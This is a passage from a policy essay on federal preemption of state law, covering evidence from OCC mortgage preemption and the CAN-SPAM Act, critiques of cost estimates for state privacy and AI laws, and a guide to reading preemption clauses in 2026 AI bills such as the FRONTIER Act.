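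Carpenter and Moss would call this a motive, not proof. GAO's *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that fewer than 2% of banks had switched between state and federal charters from 1990 to 2004. It also noted that state regulators depend on fees too, so both sides of the argument had budgets to protect. The 2% figure is only partly reassuring, because one very large bank can matter more to a regulator's budget than hundreds of small ones. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved to national charters in 2004.

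#### What happened to the loans

The rules freed some lenders from state law and left others bound by it, which created a natural experiment. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. It counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have been useless, because lending standards were falling almost everywhere. Ding and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons. They compared states that had strong predatory-lending laws with states that did not, and they compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which had to obey state law throughout. Their measure was:

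*preemption effect = change in national banks' relative odds of default ÷ change in independents' relative odds of default*

Both sets of odds compare loans in states with strong laws to national banks' loans in the other states. Before the rule, a national bank's fixed-rate refinance loan in a strong-law state had 0.65 times the odds of default of a similar national-bank loan elsewhere, which suggests that state laws were helping to prevent defaults. After the rule, the figure was about 0.86, an increase of roughly 32%. The independents' figure rose by about 10% over the same period, so Ding and colleagues attribute the remaining 20% to preemption (1.32 divided by 1.10 is 1.20).

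The other results were much weaker. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the effect was about 1% for loans made in 2004 and zero for those made in 2005 and 2006. For loans to buy a home, national banks did no worse than the independents, and sometimes slightly better. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is because most state laws were stricter about refinancing, so preemption removed less protection from home-purchase loans. They had expected the strongest effect in refinancing for this reason, which makes the explanation more convincing, but it doesn't explain the tiny effect on adjustable-rate refinancing. The sample covered only risky mortgages that lenders had sold to investors, and it left out loans that had ended before December 2006. State attorneys general were parties to the dispute, and according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More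 Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010), a programme for them at Columbia Law School paid for the research.

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar reached a similar conclusion by looking at the terms of the loans. Their *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019) found that national banks made more loans with penalties for early repayment after the rule. An earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (2015), put the increase at about 14% on the most cautious estimate. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, competing lenders still under state law also made more loans with risky features that those laws allowed, such as interest-only payments. If preemption also made the independents' loans riskier, Ding and colleagues' 20% may be too low, because they used the independents as their comparison group.

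The harm may have been smaller than these figures imply. National banks were buying independent mortgage companies at the time, so some of the bad loans on their books may have come from lenders that would have made similar loans, on somewhat tighter terms, if they had stayed independent.

*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) estimates that preemption raised annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006, and also raised house prices and local employment. Borrowers fell behind on their loans less often during the boom but more often during the bust, so anyone judging the rule in 2006 would have seen mostly its benefits.

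#### The courts and the 2010 cutback

The Supreme Court first strengthened the OCC's position and then weakened it. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), it held that states could not supervise national banks' mortgage subsidiaries, even though the subsidiaries were chartered under state law. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), it held that a state attorney general could sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law. The OCC's second rule had forbidden such suits. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* treats both cases as disputes over "visitorial powers", an old term for the right to inspect and supervise a corporation.

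Congress narrowed preemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and national banks' subsidiaries lost their immunity from state law. Federal law now overrides a state consumer finance law for the banks themselves mainly if the state law discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, a test the Supreme Court had set out in 1996. The OCC must also decide preemption case by case instead of displacing whole categories of state law at once. Mondaq's *OCC Defends Federal Bank Preemption* reports that Acting Comptroller Rodney Hood later defended preemption, saying that uniform rules had helped banks develop national products.

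The evidence of harm is good for refinancing and thin for other loans. The evidence that banks influenced the OCC is weaker. National City asked for the first ruling, and national banks supported the general rules, but the OCC had argued for broad preemption for years and had its own reasons to want more authority. An agency that courts an industry to expand its own power may do the same damage as one that gives in to lobbying. OCC preemption is therefore a plausible but unproven case of corrosive capture.

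### The CAN-SPAM Act

In September 2003 California passed one of the strictest email laws in the country. Its opt-in rule barred companies from sending marketing email to Californians unless the recipient had asked for it or already did business with the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

It never did, at least in that form. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. Under the federal Act's opt-out rule, a company may email anyone until that person objects. The sender must not use false headers or misleading subject lines, must give a postal address, and must stop within ten business days of being asked. The Act supersedes any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except to the extent that the law prohibits "falsity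 or deception". Internet providers, state attorneys general and federal agencies can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients cannot.

The preemption clause was broader than its exception might suggest. In 2006 a federal appeals court considered an Oklahoma law that made senders liable for inaccurate information in their emails. It ruled that the exception protected state laws against something like fraud, not laws that punished harmless mistakes.

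Marketers had wanted this kind of bill. Their main trade group, the Direct Marketing Association, resisted federal spam legislation until 2002, when it began to support a national law, but it opposed opt-in rules. Large internet companies that were spending heavily on filtering spam also supported federal action. But several state attorneys general wrote to House leaders in November 2003 to complain of loopholes and of standards of proof that would make the law hard to enforce.

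Lobbying was not the only reason the Act passed. Congress found that unsolicited marketing had grown from an estimated 7% of email in 2001 to more than half, and voters were fed up with spam. The Senate passed its version by 97 votes to none. The case for a single national rule was also unusually strong, because an email address does not reveal where its owner lives. A shop in Ohio could not easily tell which of its messages would reach California, so in practice California's opt-in rule might have applied nationwide. People who prefer opt-in would have welcomed that, but voters in the other 49 states had not chosen it.

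The public's loss is harder to measure because California's opt-in rule never took effect, so nobody can compare Californians' inboxes with anyone else's, as Kennedy's subcommittee compared air fares. The worst spammers hid their identities, often worked from abroad, and ignored federal law as they would have ignored California's. An opt-in rule would have mattered mostly for companies that obey the law. It would have spared people a good deal of unwanted but honest advertising, while making it somewhat harder for small businesses to find customers. Whether people would have been better off depends on how much they dislike the advertising.

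Marketers probably influenced the choice of opt-out, given what they asked for and what they got, but the near-unanimous votes make it hard to say how much their efforts changed, and harm is also unproven. Someone who believes that people should not have to refuse each sender in turn can fairly call the Act a bad bargain, but that is not enough to show capture. The same disagreement arises over current privacy bills.

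### Features that recur

In all the cases where harm is well established, the evidence came from businesses the federal rule did not reach, such as airlines flying only within California or Texas, trucks carrying chickens, and mortgage companies still under state law. Variation between states is a nuisance for national companies, but it helps people find out whether a rule works. A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, preserves some of that variation, while a ceiling removes it. If the ceiling arrives before a state law takes effect, no one can collect evidence of how the state law works. Critics of the ceiling then have little proof of harm, whether or not they are right.

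Comparisons between states still need care, because states differ in weather, wealth and much else, and companies can move to wherever the rules suit them. The airline and mortgage studies are persuasive mainly because they also look at the same company under different rules, or at different companies in the same state.

The companies' influence was harder to prove than the harm, except in the email case. Their public positions are usually easy to find, but evidence that officials would have chosen differently without the companies' influence is missing. In three of the cases, the officials had their own motives. The ICC wanted authority over trucks, the OCC wanted to keep and attract banks, and members of Congress wanted to be seen doing something about spam.

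Each regime also addressed a real problem but went further than the problem required. Unsafe trucks justified safety rules, but the regime also limited new companies. Fraudulent email justified a ban on fraud, but Congress also created a national right to send honest advertising to people who had not asked for it. National banks had a fair complaint about conflicting state laws, but the OCC also stopped state officials from enforcing the state laws that still applied to them. Such extra provisions are worth checking first in a bill, because the public argument for it seldom mentions them and the companies that want them have every reason to know they are there.

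## When one national rule serves the public

AI companies may have as fair a complaint about conflicting state laws as national banks had in 2003. Anyone who argues that a preemption bill is against the public interest therefore needs to work out what the public would gain, as well as lose, from a single national rule.

### The case for a national rule

Supporters of preemption often call existing state laws a "patchwork", and their most familiar argument is that complying with it duplicates costs. A company that sells in every state has to pay lawyers to read each state's law, and may have to write separate notices and keep separate records, even if the laws require nearly the same thing. Consumers get no extra protection for that money and probably pay some of it in higher prices.

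Much of this cost is fixed, so it burdens small companies most, as Peltzman observed of drug testing. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that state AI laws therefore help the large companies they are meant to restrain. This is a good argument against laws that apply to every company, but many state laws don't. Most state privacy laws cover only companies that handle data on more than a certain number of people, and Minnesota, Nebraska and Texas exempt small businesses, according to *The State of Privacy* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that supports preemption. State laws on the most capable AI models usually have high thresholds too.

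Large states can also end up setting rules for the whole country, as California might have done with its opt-in email law. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, say that a company operating nationwide in effect has to follow the strictest state's rules.

Some AI risks also cross state lines. A developer trains a model once and people use it everywhere, so a cyberattack carried out with it could do damage in any state. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the June 2026 draft as setting one federal baseline for developing the most advanced models, while leaving states most of their authority over how people use AI. That division is sensible, if the clause actually establishes it.

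*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the strongest national security argument for a single national rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock, who favours regulating catastrophic AI risks, thinks the government was improvising with powers that Congress never intended for AI, and that it needs years to build the right expertise. He also thinks states would struggle to do the job. Illinois will require outside audits, but the companies pay their own auditors and no state agency has explicit authority to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be lenient. The federal draft would let an agency license auditors and revoke their licences.

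This is a better argument for a strong federal law than for preemption, because Congress could create the agency and leave the state laws alone. However, the bill may need to include preemption to get enough votes. Bullock would accept what he calls "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal duties. He thinks the June draft cancels too much state law and would do more harm than good as written.

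A national rule could also protect people in states that have no comprehensive privacy law. Nearly half of Americans live in such states, according to *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

### What the cost estimates measure

ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* gives the best-known estimate, that differing state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. ITIF scored each state by counting its privacy restrictions from a list of 15, then added a share of other states' restrictions because companies sell across borders. It adjusted the scores for how much each industry relies on software and compared them with the industry's profits. Each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39% fall in profits. California's 2018 law added ten restrictions, so ITIF estimated its annual cost in California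 at $46 billion, or 3.9% of the $1.19 trillion that the state's industries earned in 2020. It estimated the cost to businesses in other states at another $32 billion.

To estimate the national cost, ITIF assumed that all 50 states would pass privacy laws within 15 years, 32 of them in the first five. Under that assumption, it estimated that out-of-state laws would cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. States have moved more slowly. *2026 Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026), from the software industry group BSA, counts 22 states with comprehensive privacy laws.

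The method has more serious problems than the forecast. ITIF adjusted for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. Anything else that held down profits in states with many privacy laws could look like a cost of those laws. ITIF checked its California figure against a $55 billion forecast commissioned by the state's attorney general, but that forecast relied heavily on companies' own predictions, and ITIF concedes it was probably somewhat too high.

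ITIF also counted restrictions without checking whether they conflicted. By its method, fifty identical laws would cost as much as fifty incompatible ones with the same number of restrictions. In the full headline of its press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), ITIF described the trillion dollars as the extra cost compared with a single federal law, but the figure is the total cost of the state laws alone. ITIF (2019) had estimated that a strict federal law would cost about $122 billion a year. About 85% of that came from companies having less data and less effective advertising, and only $2.7 billion from duplicative enforcement. Limiting the data companies have is much of the purpose of a privacy law. A lenient federal law would avoid most of this cost, but the saving would come from its leniency, not its uniformity.

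#### Estimates for AI laws

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Before the law took effect, the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, estimated that it would leave Colorado with about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less output in 2030. The Institute used an economic model and assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries. It called 1% conservative but had no data showing that costs would rise by that much. It also mostly left out the effects on consumers, including any benefit from less discrimination.

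The Institute's separate estimates for the technology sector range from 328 jobs to 30,359. For the lowest, it assumed that growth in venture capital would fall by 17%, a figure from a study of Europe's privacy law. For the highest, it took the same study's figure of a roughly 40% fall in the money raised per deal and applied it to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth. The Colorado Sun's opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) quotes the highest estimate.

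Crenshaw and Richards then extended this work to the whole country. They warn that a 1% fall in productivity could mean losing up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They say the Common Sense Institute projected that fall for Colorado, but the institute took the 1% from a study of Florida and described it as an assumption. They also assume that Colorado's requirements apply in every state, so they are estimating the effect of one uniform rule. Even if the estimate were right, it would be an argument against Colorado's rule, not against differences between states.

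California's official estimates are easier to check. The state commissioned economists to study its new privacy rules, including rules on automated decisions. They assumed a business's first risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, for a total of $6,768. They put the first-year cost of the whole package at about $3.4 billion. A state that wants to pass a rule has some reason to prefer a low figure, and an opponent has reason to prefer a high one. Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* that the estimates are too low.

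Rinehart asked three chatbots to pose as compliance officers. Two estimated that the first risk assessment would take 400 to 580 hours, and the third estimated 90 to 250. These answers may help spot tasks the economists forgot, but they are not evidence of what companies spend. His ten-year totals also look wrong. He uses the state's numbers to put the cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the state estimated $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million a year after that, or less than $0.8 billion over ten years.

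None of these studies measured what a national rule would save if it were as strict as the state laws it replaced. A representative of The App Association, a trade group for small developers, similarly conceded to S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

### Whether state duties conflict or repeat

If two states require the same privacy notice, a company can use one notice for both. If one state allows 30 days to answer a request and another allows 60, the company can answer everyone within 30. If both want the same facts on different forms, the company has to do some pointless paperwork, which a common form would fix. Complying with both states is impossible only when one requires what the other forbids.

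State privacy laws mostly repeat each other. ITIF compared 21 of them and found "more significant areas of consensus" than of contention, a finding that is especially credible because ITIF wants Congress to override these laws. Nineteen define personal data the same way, and all 21 let people obtain and delete their data. ITIF found two main differences. Twelve states require companies to honour a universal opt-out, which lets a person refuse all covered data transfers at once. States also differ on whether a company always gets a chance to correct a violation before it faces a penalty. Neither difference forces a company to break one law to obey another. A company can honour the opt-out everywhere, though it would lose some advertising revenue, and if it obeys the law it has no violation to correct.

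BSA similarly found that 21 of the 22 states use the same basic model. California is the exception, with an agency that writes regulations on more than 20 topics. Crenshaw (2026) also counts Maryland among the costly outliers. If the real complaint is about one or two states' laws, a federal law that also overrides all the others needs further justification.

The laws on the most capable AI models are also alike. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills and laws with international rules and found the same four duties in all of them. Developers must write a safety plan, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The states differ more on which models and companies to cover. Illinois requires outside audits, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they use them, so a developer can have the audit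 Illinois requires without breaking California's rules.

State laws on the use of AI vary more. *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, gives the example of a business that uses AI to screen job applicants, write to patients and decide on insurance coverage. It might face three sets of rules at once, possibly all from the same state. A federal law about developing models would not help that business much, and neither would uniform national rules if Congress kept separate ones for each use.

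### The case for leaving it to the states

States can try different rules and see which work. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. According to CSIS, the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left out this requirement. Legislators also removed mandatory audits from the California and New York bills, but Illinois kept them, so people may eventually be able to compare the results. Privacy law has developed in the same way. *Data privacy and protection in the US*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes states such as Delaware and Minnesota adding new duties to a shared framework.

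States have also acted faster than Congress. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur et al., 2026) cites a count of state AI laws that rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. It also found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, 18 of which had published reports, but these reports emphasized benefits and often discussed risks only briefly. State policymakers often lack technical expertise, which supports Bullock's view that the federal government should do the most complex work.

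The states have a stronger case on enforcement. Every privacy law that ITIF compared gives enforcement powers to the state's attorney general, and California also has a specialist agency. No state passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2025, and Loyola University Chicago's *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement* describes states concentrating on enforcing the laws they already had. If a single federal agency does all the enforcement, one budget cut or industry-friendly appointment can weaken it everywhere, whereas a company facing many enforcers would have to win over all of them.

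### Weighing the cost saved against the harm

The net gain to the public from a national rule, *V*, is roughly:

*V = S − H*

*S* is the compliance cost that the national rule saves, and *H* is the extra harm that it allows, both compared with state law alone. *S* is negative if the rule adds more cost than it saves, and *H* is negative if it prevents more harm than the state laws would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Americans live in states with an AI law and half do not. The state laws prevent $9 billion of harm a year. A weaker federal rule would, in each half of the country, cost companies $1 billion a year and prevent $4 billion of harm. If the state laws mostly impose the same duties, companies can meet them all with one system for $4 billion a year. If the duties conflict, companies need several systems and pay $8 billion.

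A federal floor would add protection only in the half of the country without state laws, assuming that companies already obeying state laws meet the weaker federal rule at no extra cost. A federal ceiling would leave only the federal rule, and the moratorium here would leave no rule in place.

| Billions of dollars a year (invented) | Cost saved (*S*) | Extra harm (*H*) | Net gain (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
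| Floor, in either case | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Ceiling, if state duties repeat | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Ceiling, if state duties conflict | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Moratorium, if state duties repeat | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Moratorium, if state duties conflict | 8 | 9 | −1 |

The ceiling beats the floor only if complying with the state laws costs more than $6 billion a year, which is why it matters so much whether the duties conflict. The ceiling would also shift harm in a way its totals don't show. People in states with laws would suffer $5 billion more harm, and people elsewhere would suffer $4 billion less.

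The strength of the federal rule matters just as much. If it prevented only $1 billion of harm in each half of the country, the ceiling would allow an extra $7 billion of harm and leave the public worse off, even if the state duties conflicted. The privacy group EPIC similarly argued in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, the 2026 privacy bill, that weak rules with broad preemption are worse than no federal law.

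The case for a federal rule also depends on whom state laws already protect. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Crenshaw and Richards say, then people in states without a law already get some of the benefit. A federal rule would add less for them, and a federal ceiling on state rules could reduce protection across the whole country. Supporters of preemption therefore can't fully rely on both the argument that California regulates everyone and the argument that half the country is unprotected.

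Harm is harder to estimate in dollars than compliance costs. University of Vermont's *Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) cites an IBM finding that data breaches cost an average of $1.04 million more at organizations that complied poorly with regulations, but badly run organizations may be worse at both compliance and security. Even where nobody can estimate the harm, we can work out how much would outweigh the savings. A ceiling that saves $2 billion a year leaves the public worse off if it allows more than $2 billion a year of extra harm. The table also leaves out future state laws. Because AI changes so quickly, a ceiling or moratorium might harm the public more by blocking future laws than by cancelling existing ones.

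### A preemptive law written for the public

Congress could get most of the savings from a single national rule without giving up much protection by displacing state laws only on subjects where it sets duties of its own, and by making those duties at least as strong as those most states already share. ITIF's advice on privacy doesn't meet this standard. Nearly every state ITIF studied limits companies to collecting the data they reasonably need, yet ITIF recommends that Congress leave that duty out. Leaving it out might be good policy for other reasons, but the need for uniformity doesn't justify it.

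Congress would normally set a floor, which states could exceed, and reserve ceilings for areas where differences between state laws create the costs, such as forms, definitions and incompatible technical requirements. For example, a developer could file one incident report that every state accepted, while states could still require more safety testing. Exemptions for small companies would depend on their size, so that large companies could not use small ones as an argument for weaker rules for everyone.

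State laws would stay in force until the federal duties applied and the responsible agency had the staff and money to enforce them. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rule too. Any federal limit on stricter state rules would expire after a short period. In the meantime, a few states could get permission to keep stricter rules, so that Congress could compare them with the federal rule when it voted again.

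## How to read the preemption clause of an AI bill

To weigh what a national rule would save against the harm it would allow, a reader has to know which state laws it would displace. In an AI bill, that usually depends on a clause of a page or two and on definitions that may be dozens of pages away.

Congress has considered several preemption clauses since 2025. The first was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a three-year clause in section 121. They then rewrote the parts about advanced models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. On 19 November, Trahan proposed revisions that would change its federal standard from a maximum to a minimum,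 which states could exceed.

### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The larger ones must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *What is California's AI safety law*, from Brookings, describes these as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

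New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and requires large developers to keep the state informed of who owns them.

These laws impose fairly light requirements. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a plan with only a cursory description of its safety practices, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

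Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination put duties on businesses that use AI to help make decisions, and it required developers to give those businesses documentation about their systems. A preemption clause might displace one set of duties and leave the other in place, so Colorado's law is a useful test of what a clause covers.

### The subject of the clause

Start with what the clause covers. A state can regulate how a company builds an AI model, how people use it, or both.

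The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. An automated decision system could be a simple program that scores loan applications, so the moratorium might have blocked state laws on software that few people would call AI.

The June draft would displace only laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, such as choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

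This clause is much narrower than the moratorium, but it still covers far more developers than the draft's safety duties, which apply only to companies that train very large models and have more than $50 million in annual revenue. The clause applies to any model, and it counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for a particular job) as a developer. For example, a state might require hospitals to test X-ray models on images from patients of all ages before using them. If a hospital fine-tuned a small model to read X-rays, the clause could displace that requirement, and the draft's safety duties would not replace it.

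The American Action Forum notes that the line between development and use is also hard to draw. The law firm DLA Piper, in *US Federal*, expects state laws on chatbots to remain unaffected. That is probably right for a law that makes a chatbot tell users it is not human. The Future of Privacy Forum is less sure about laws that would change how a company trains or tests a model before release. A state that wanted to protect chatbot users would therefore be safer regulating what the released product does than how the company trains it.

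The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by listing three subjects on which states could not impose new obligations on developers: disclosures about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the June draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act probably would not preempt that law, because it covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risks.

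The incident-reporting item is broader than the other two. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without requiring a frontier model or a catastrophic danger. The clause might therefore displace a state law that made chatbot developers tell the health department whenever an adult went to hospital after following a chatbot's medical advice, even though such a law has little to do with catastrophic risk. The item's heading, "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", supports a narrower reading. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "frontier" to the item's text.

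### The linking words

The next step is to look at the words that connect state law to the subject. "Relating to" is among the broadest. The Airline Deregulation Act used this phrase in its ban on state regulation, so the Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that states could not use their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. Those laws were not about airlines, but applying them to fare advertisements had a connection with fares, which was enough for the Act to preempt them.

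"In conflict with" is much narrower. If a federal law required an incident report within 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would normally stand, since a company that reported within 72 hours would satisfy both.

The June draft's phrase "specifically regulating" falls between them. A general law against fraud does not specifically regulate AI development, even if a state uses it against an AI developer. But Bullock found no existing preemption statute that uses the phrase, so courts would have no firm precedent for interpreting it. Some commentators think the draft would displace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubts that a court would read the phrase so narrowly, and the sponsors' explanation supports him. Trahan's office listed AB 2013 and part of another California law, on watermarking AI-generated content, among those the draft would preempt.

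The FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state adopts after Congress passes the Act, in which case SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stand. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the Act, in which case a state might keep a duty that matched the federal one but not a stricter one.

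The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the sponsors evidently mean it to displace existing laws. The ban on enforcing state laws as well as adopting them also suggests this. But a court might give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "new" than to a summary that Congress never voted on. The sponsors could make their intent explicit by adding "whether adopted before or after the date of enactment" to the text.

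### The savings clause

The exceptions to the 2025 moratorium would have let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws and laws that made AI easier to develop or use. A state could therefore have relaxed its rules for AI companies but not tightened them. A clause meant only to make state laws uniform would have restricted both, since relaxing the rules in one state also makes the laws less uniform.

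The June draft leaves in place laws of general applicability, state common law remedies, and laws about what happens after a developer deploys a model. It also protects powers that the Act gives to state officials.

The FRONTIER Act lists in more detail what states could still do. They could enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, protect children from harm caused by AI, and set rules for AI that state governments buy or use. This last power could give large states some influence. California could not order every developer to arrange an extra safety audit, but it might refuse to buy from those that had not.

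The Act also lets states regulate the use of AI through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, "provided that" they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. This condition limits what the savings clause protects but does not itself displace any state law. A state law that puts duties on developers would still stand if it fell outside the three listed subjects. But a company might argue that Congress would not have written the condition unless it wanted to stop states from regulating developers at all.

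### The federal duty in its place

Readers can test whether a clause offers the "one-to-one" preemption that Bullock would accept by checking whether each state duty it would displace has a federal duty that serves the same purpose. The 2025 moratorium fails this test because it would have replaced state AI laws with essentially nothing.

A bill can also contain many new rules without replacing the ones it displaces. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would create "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It would protect children who use chatbots, impose a duty of care on AI developers and end Section 230, which generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Ending Section 230 would not replace a state requirement to tell officials when someone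 steals a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act does much better. It requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and the larger ones must also publish safety plans and pay for annual audits. In some ways it is stricter than the state laws. For example, if someone steals a frontier model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, without harming anyone, the theft is a critical safety incident under the Act but not under the state laws, which require actual harm in such cases.

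The FRONTIER Act still leaves gaps. The June draft would have made developers report any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The Act leaves such failures out of its definition of a critical safety incident, but would still bar states from requiring reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation." Suppose a software update switches off the filter that stops a model from giving advice on biological weapons, and the developer notices before anyone gets hurt. States could not require a report. The developer might have to make one under a separate federal duty to report catastrophic risks, but that duty applies only to large frontier developers. California and New York would lose no existing requirement, because their laws don't cover such near misses, but they could not add one later.

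Another question is whether an agency can weaken the federal duty without changing the preemption. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which companies have federal duties. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold, some developers would no longer have to report incidents to the federal government. States still could not require them to report, because the preemption clause's incident-reporting item applies to any AI model. If the industry failed to weaken the bill in Congress, it could still lobby the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds.

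### When preemption starts and ends

The moratorium would originally have lasted ten years, and a late compromise cut this to five. The June draft's clause expires after three years. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects but has no expiration date, so it could displace state laws on those subjects for much longer.

A preemption clause with a sunset expires on a set date, so companies that favor it need Congress to pass a new law to keep it. If the clause has no sunset, its opponents are the ones who need a new law, and they have to clear the Senate's 60-vote threshold to end the preemption. States would not necessarily have to pass their laws again after a sunset, because preemption generally makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it.

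People pay less attention to the preemption clause's start date, but it can also leave a gap. Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act delays preemption until the federal duties begin. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits. If the clause displaces SB 53, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its own safety plan requirement. Developers might leave their existing plans online, but no law would require them to until the federal duty began. Congress could fix this with one sentence keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applies.

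The June draft has a similar gap. The audit requirement and the preemption would both lapse three years after enactment, but large developers would have up to a year to hire a licensed auditor. Preemption could therefore last three years, with federal audits for only two of them.

### Who enforces the law

Under both House bills, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports from developers, and could then sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. This is a safeguard against federal inaction, because one state could act on its own.

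But in the auditing sections of both bills, the federal government could take over enforcement from the states. If the US Attorney General sued a developer first, no state could sue over the same violation while that case continued. If a state sued first, its case would stop once the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. There are good reasons to stop several governments from pursuing one company over one mistake, but a slow or lenient federal case could block a stronger state one. A company trying to avoid a tough state attorney general would need to influence only one office in Washington.

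A bill can displace federal powers as well as state ones. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. This procedure would be fairer to companies than the one Anthropic had when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. But if it proved too slow or too narrow, the government would have no alternative for that kind of risk.

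### Private suits and general consumer law

A preemption clause can also affect people who sue after an injury. The June draft protects "any remedy existing under the common law of any State", including negligence suits. The FRONTIER Act's savings clause does not mention the common law, and the act bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations in the three areas. Courts have sometimes interpreted "requirement" broadly, because a verdict against a manufacturer can impose a duty on it much as a statute can. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked patients' negligence claims.

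Negligence suits would probably still be possible under the FRONTIER Act, because negligence law applies to everyone and the Act leaves general laws in place. But a developer might object if a plaintiff argued that a careful company would have hired an outside auditor, since auditing is one of the three subjects. The sponsors could prevent that argument by restoring the June wording.

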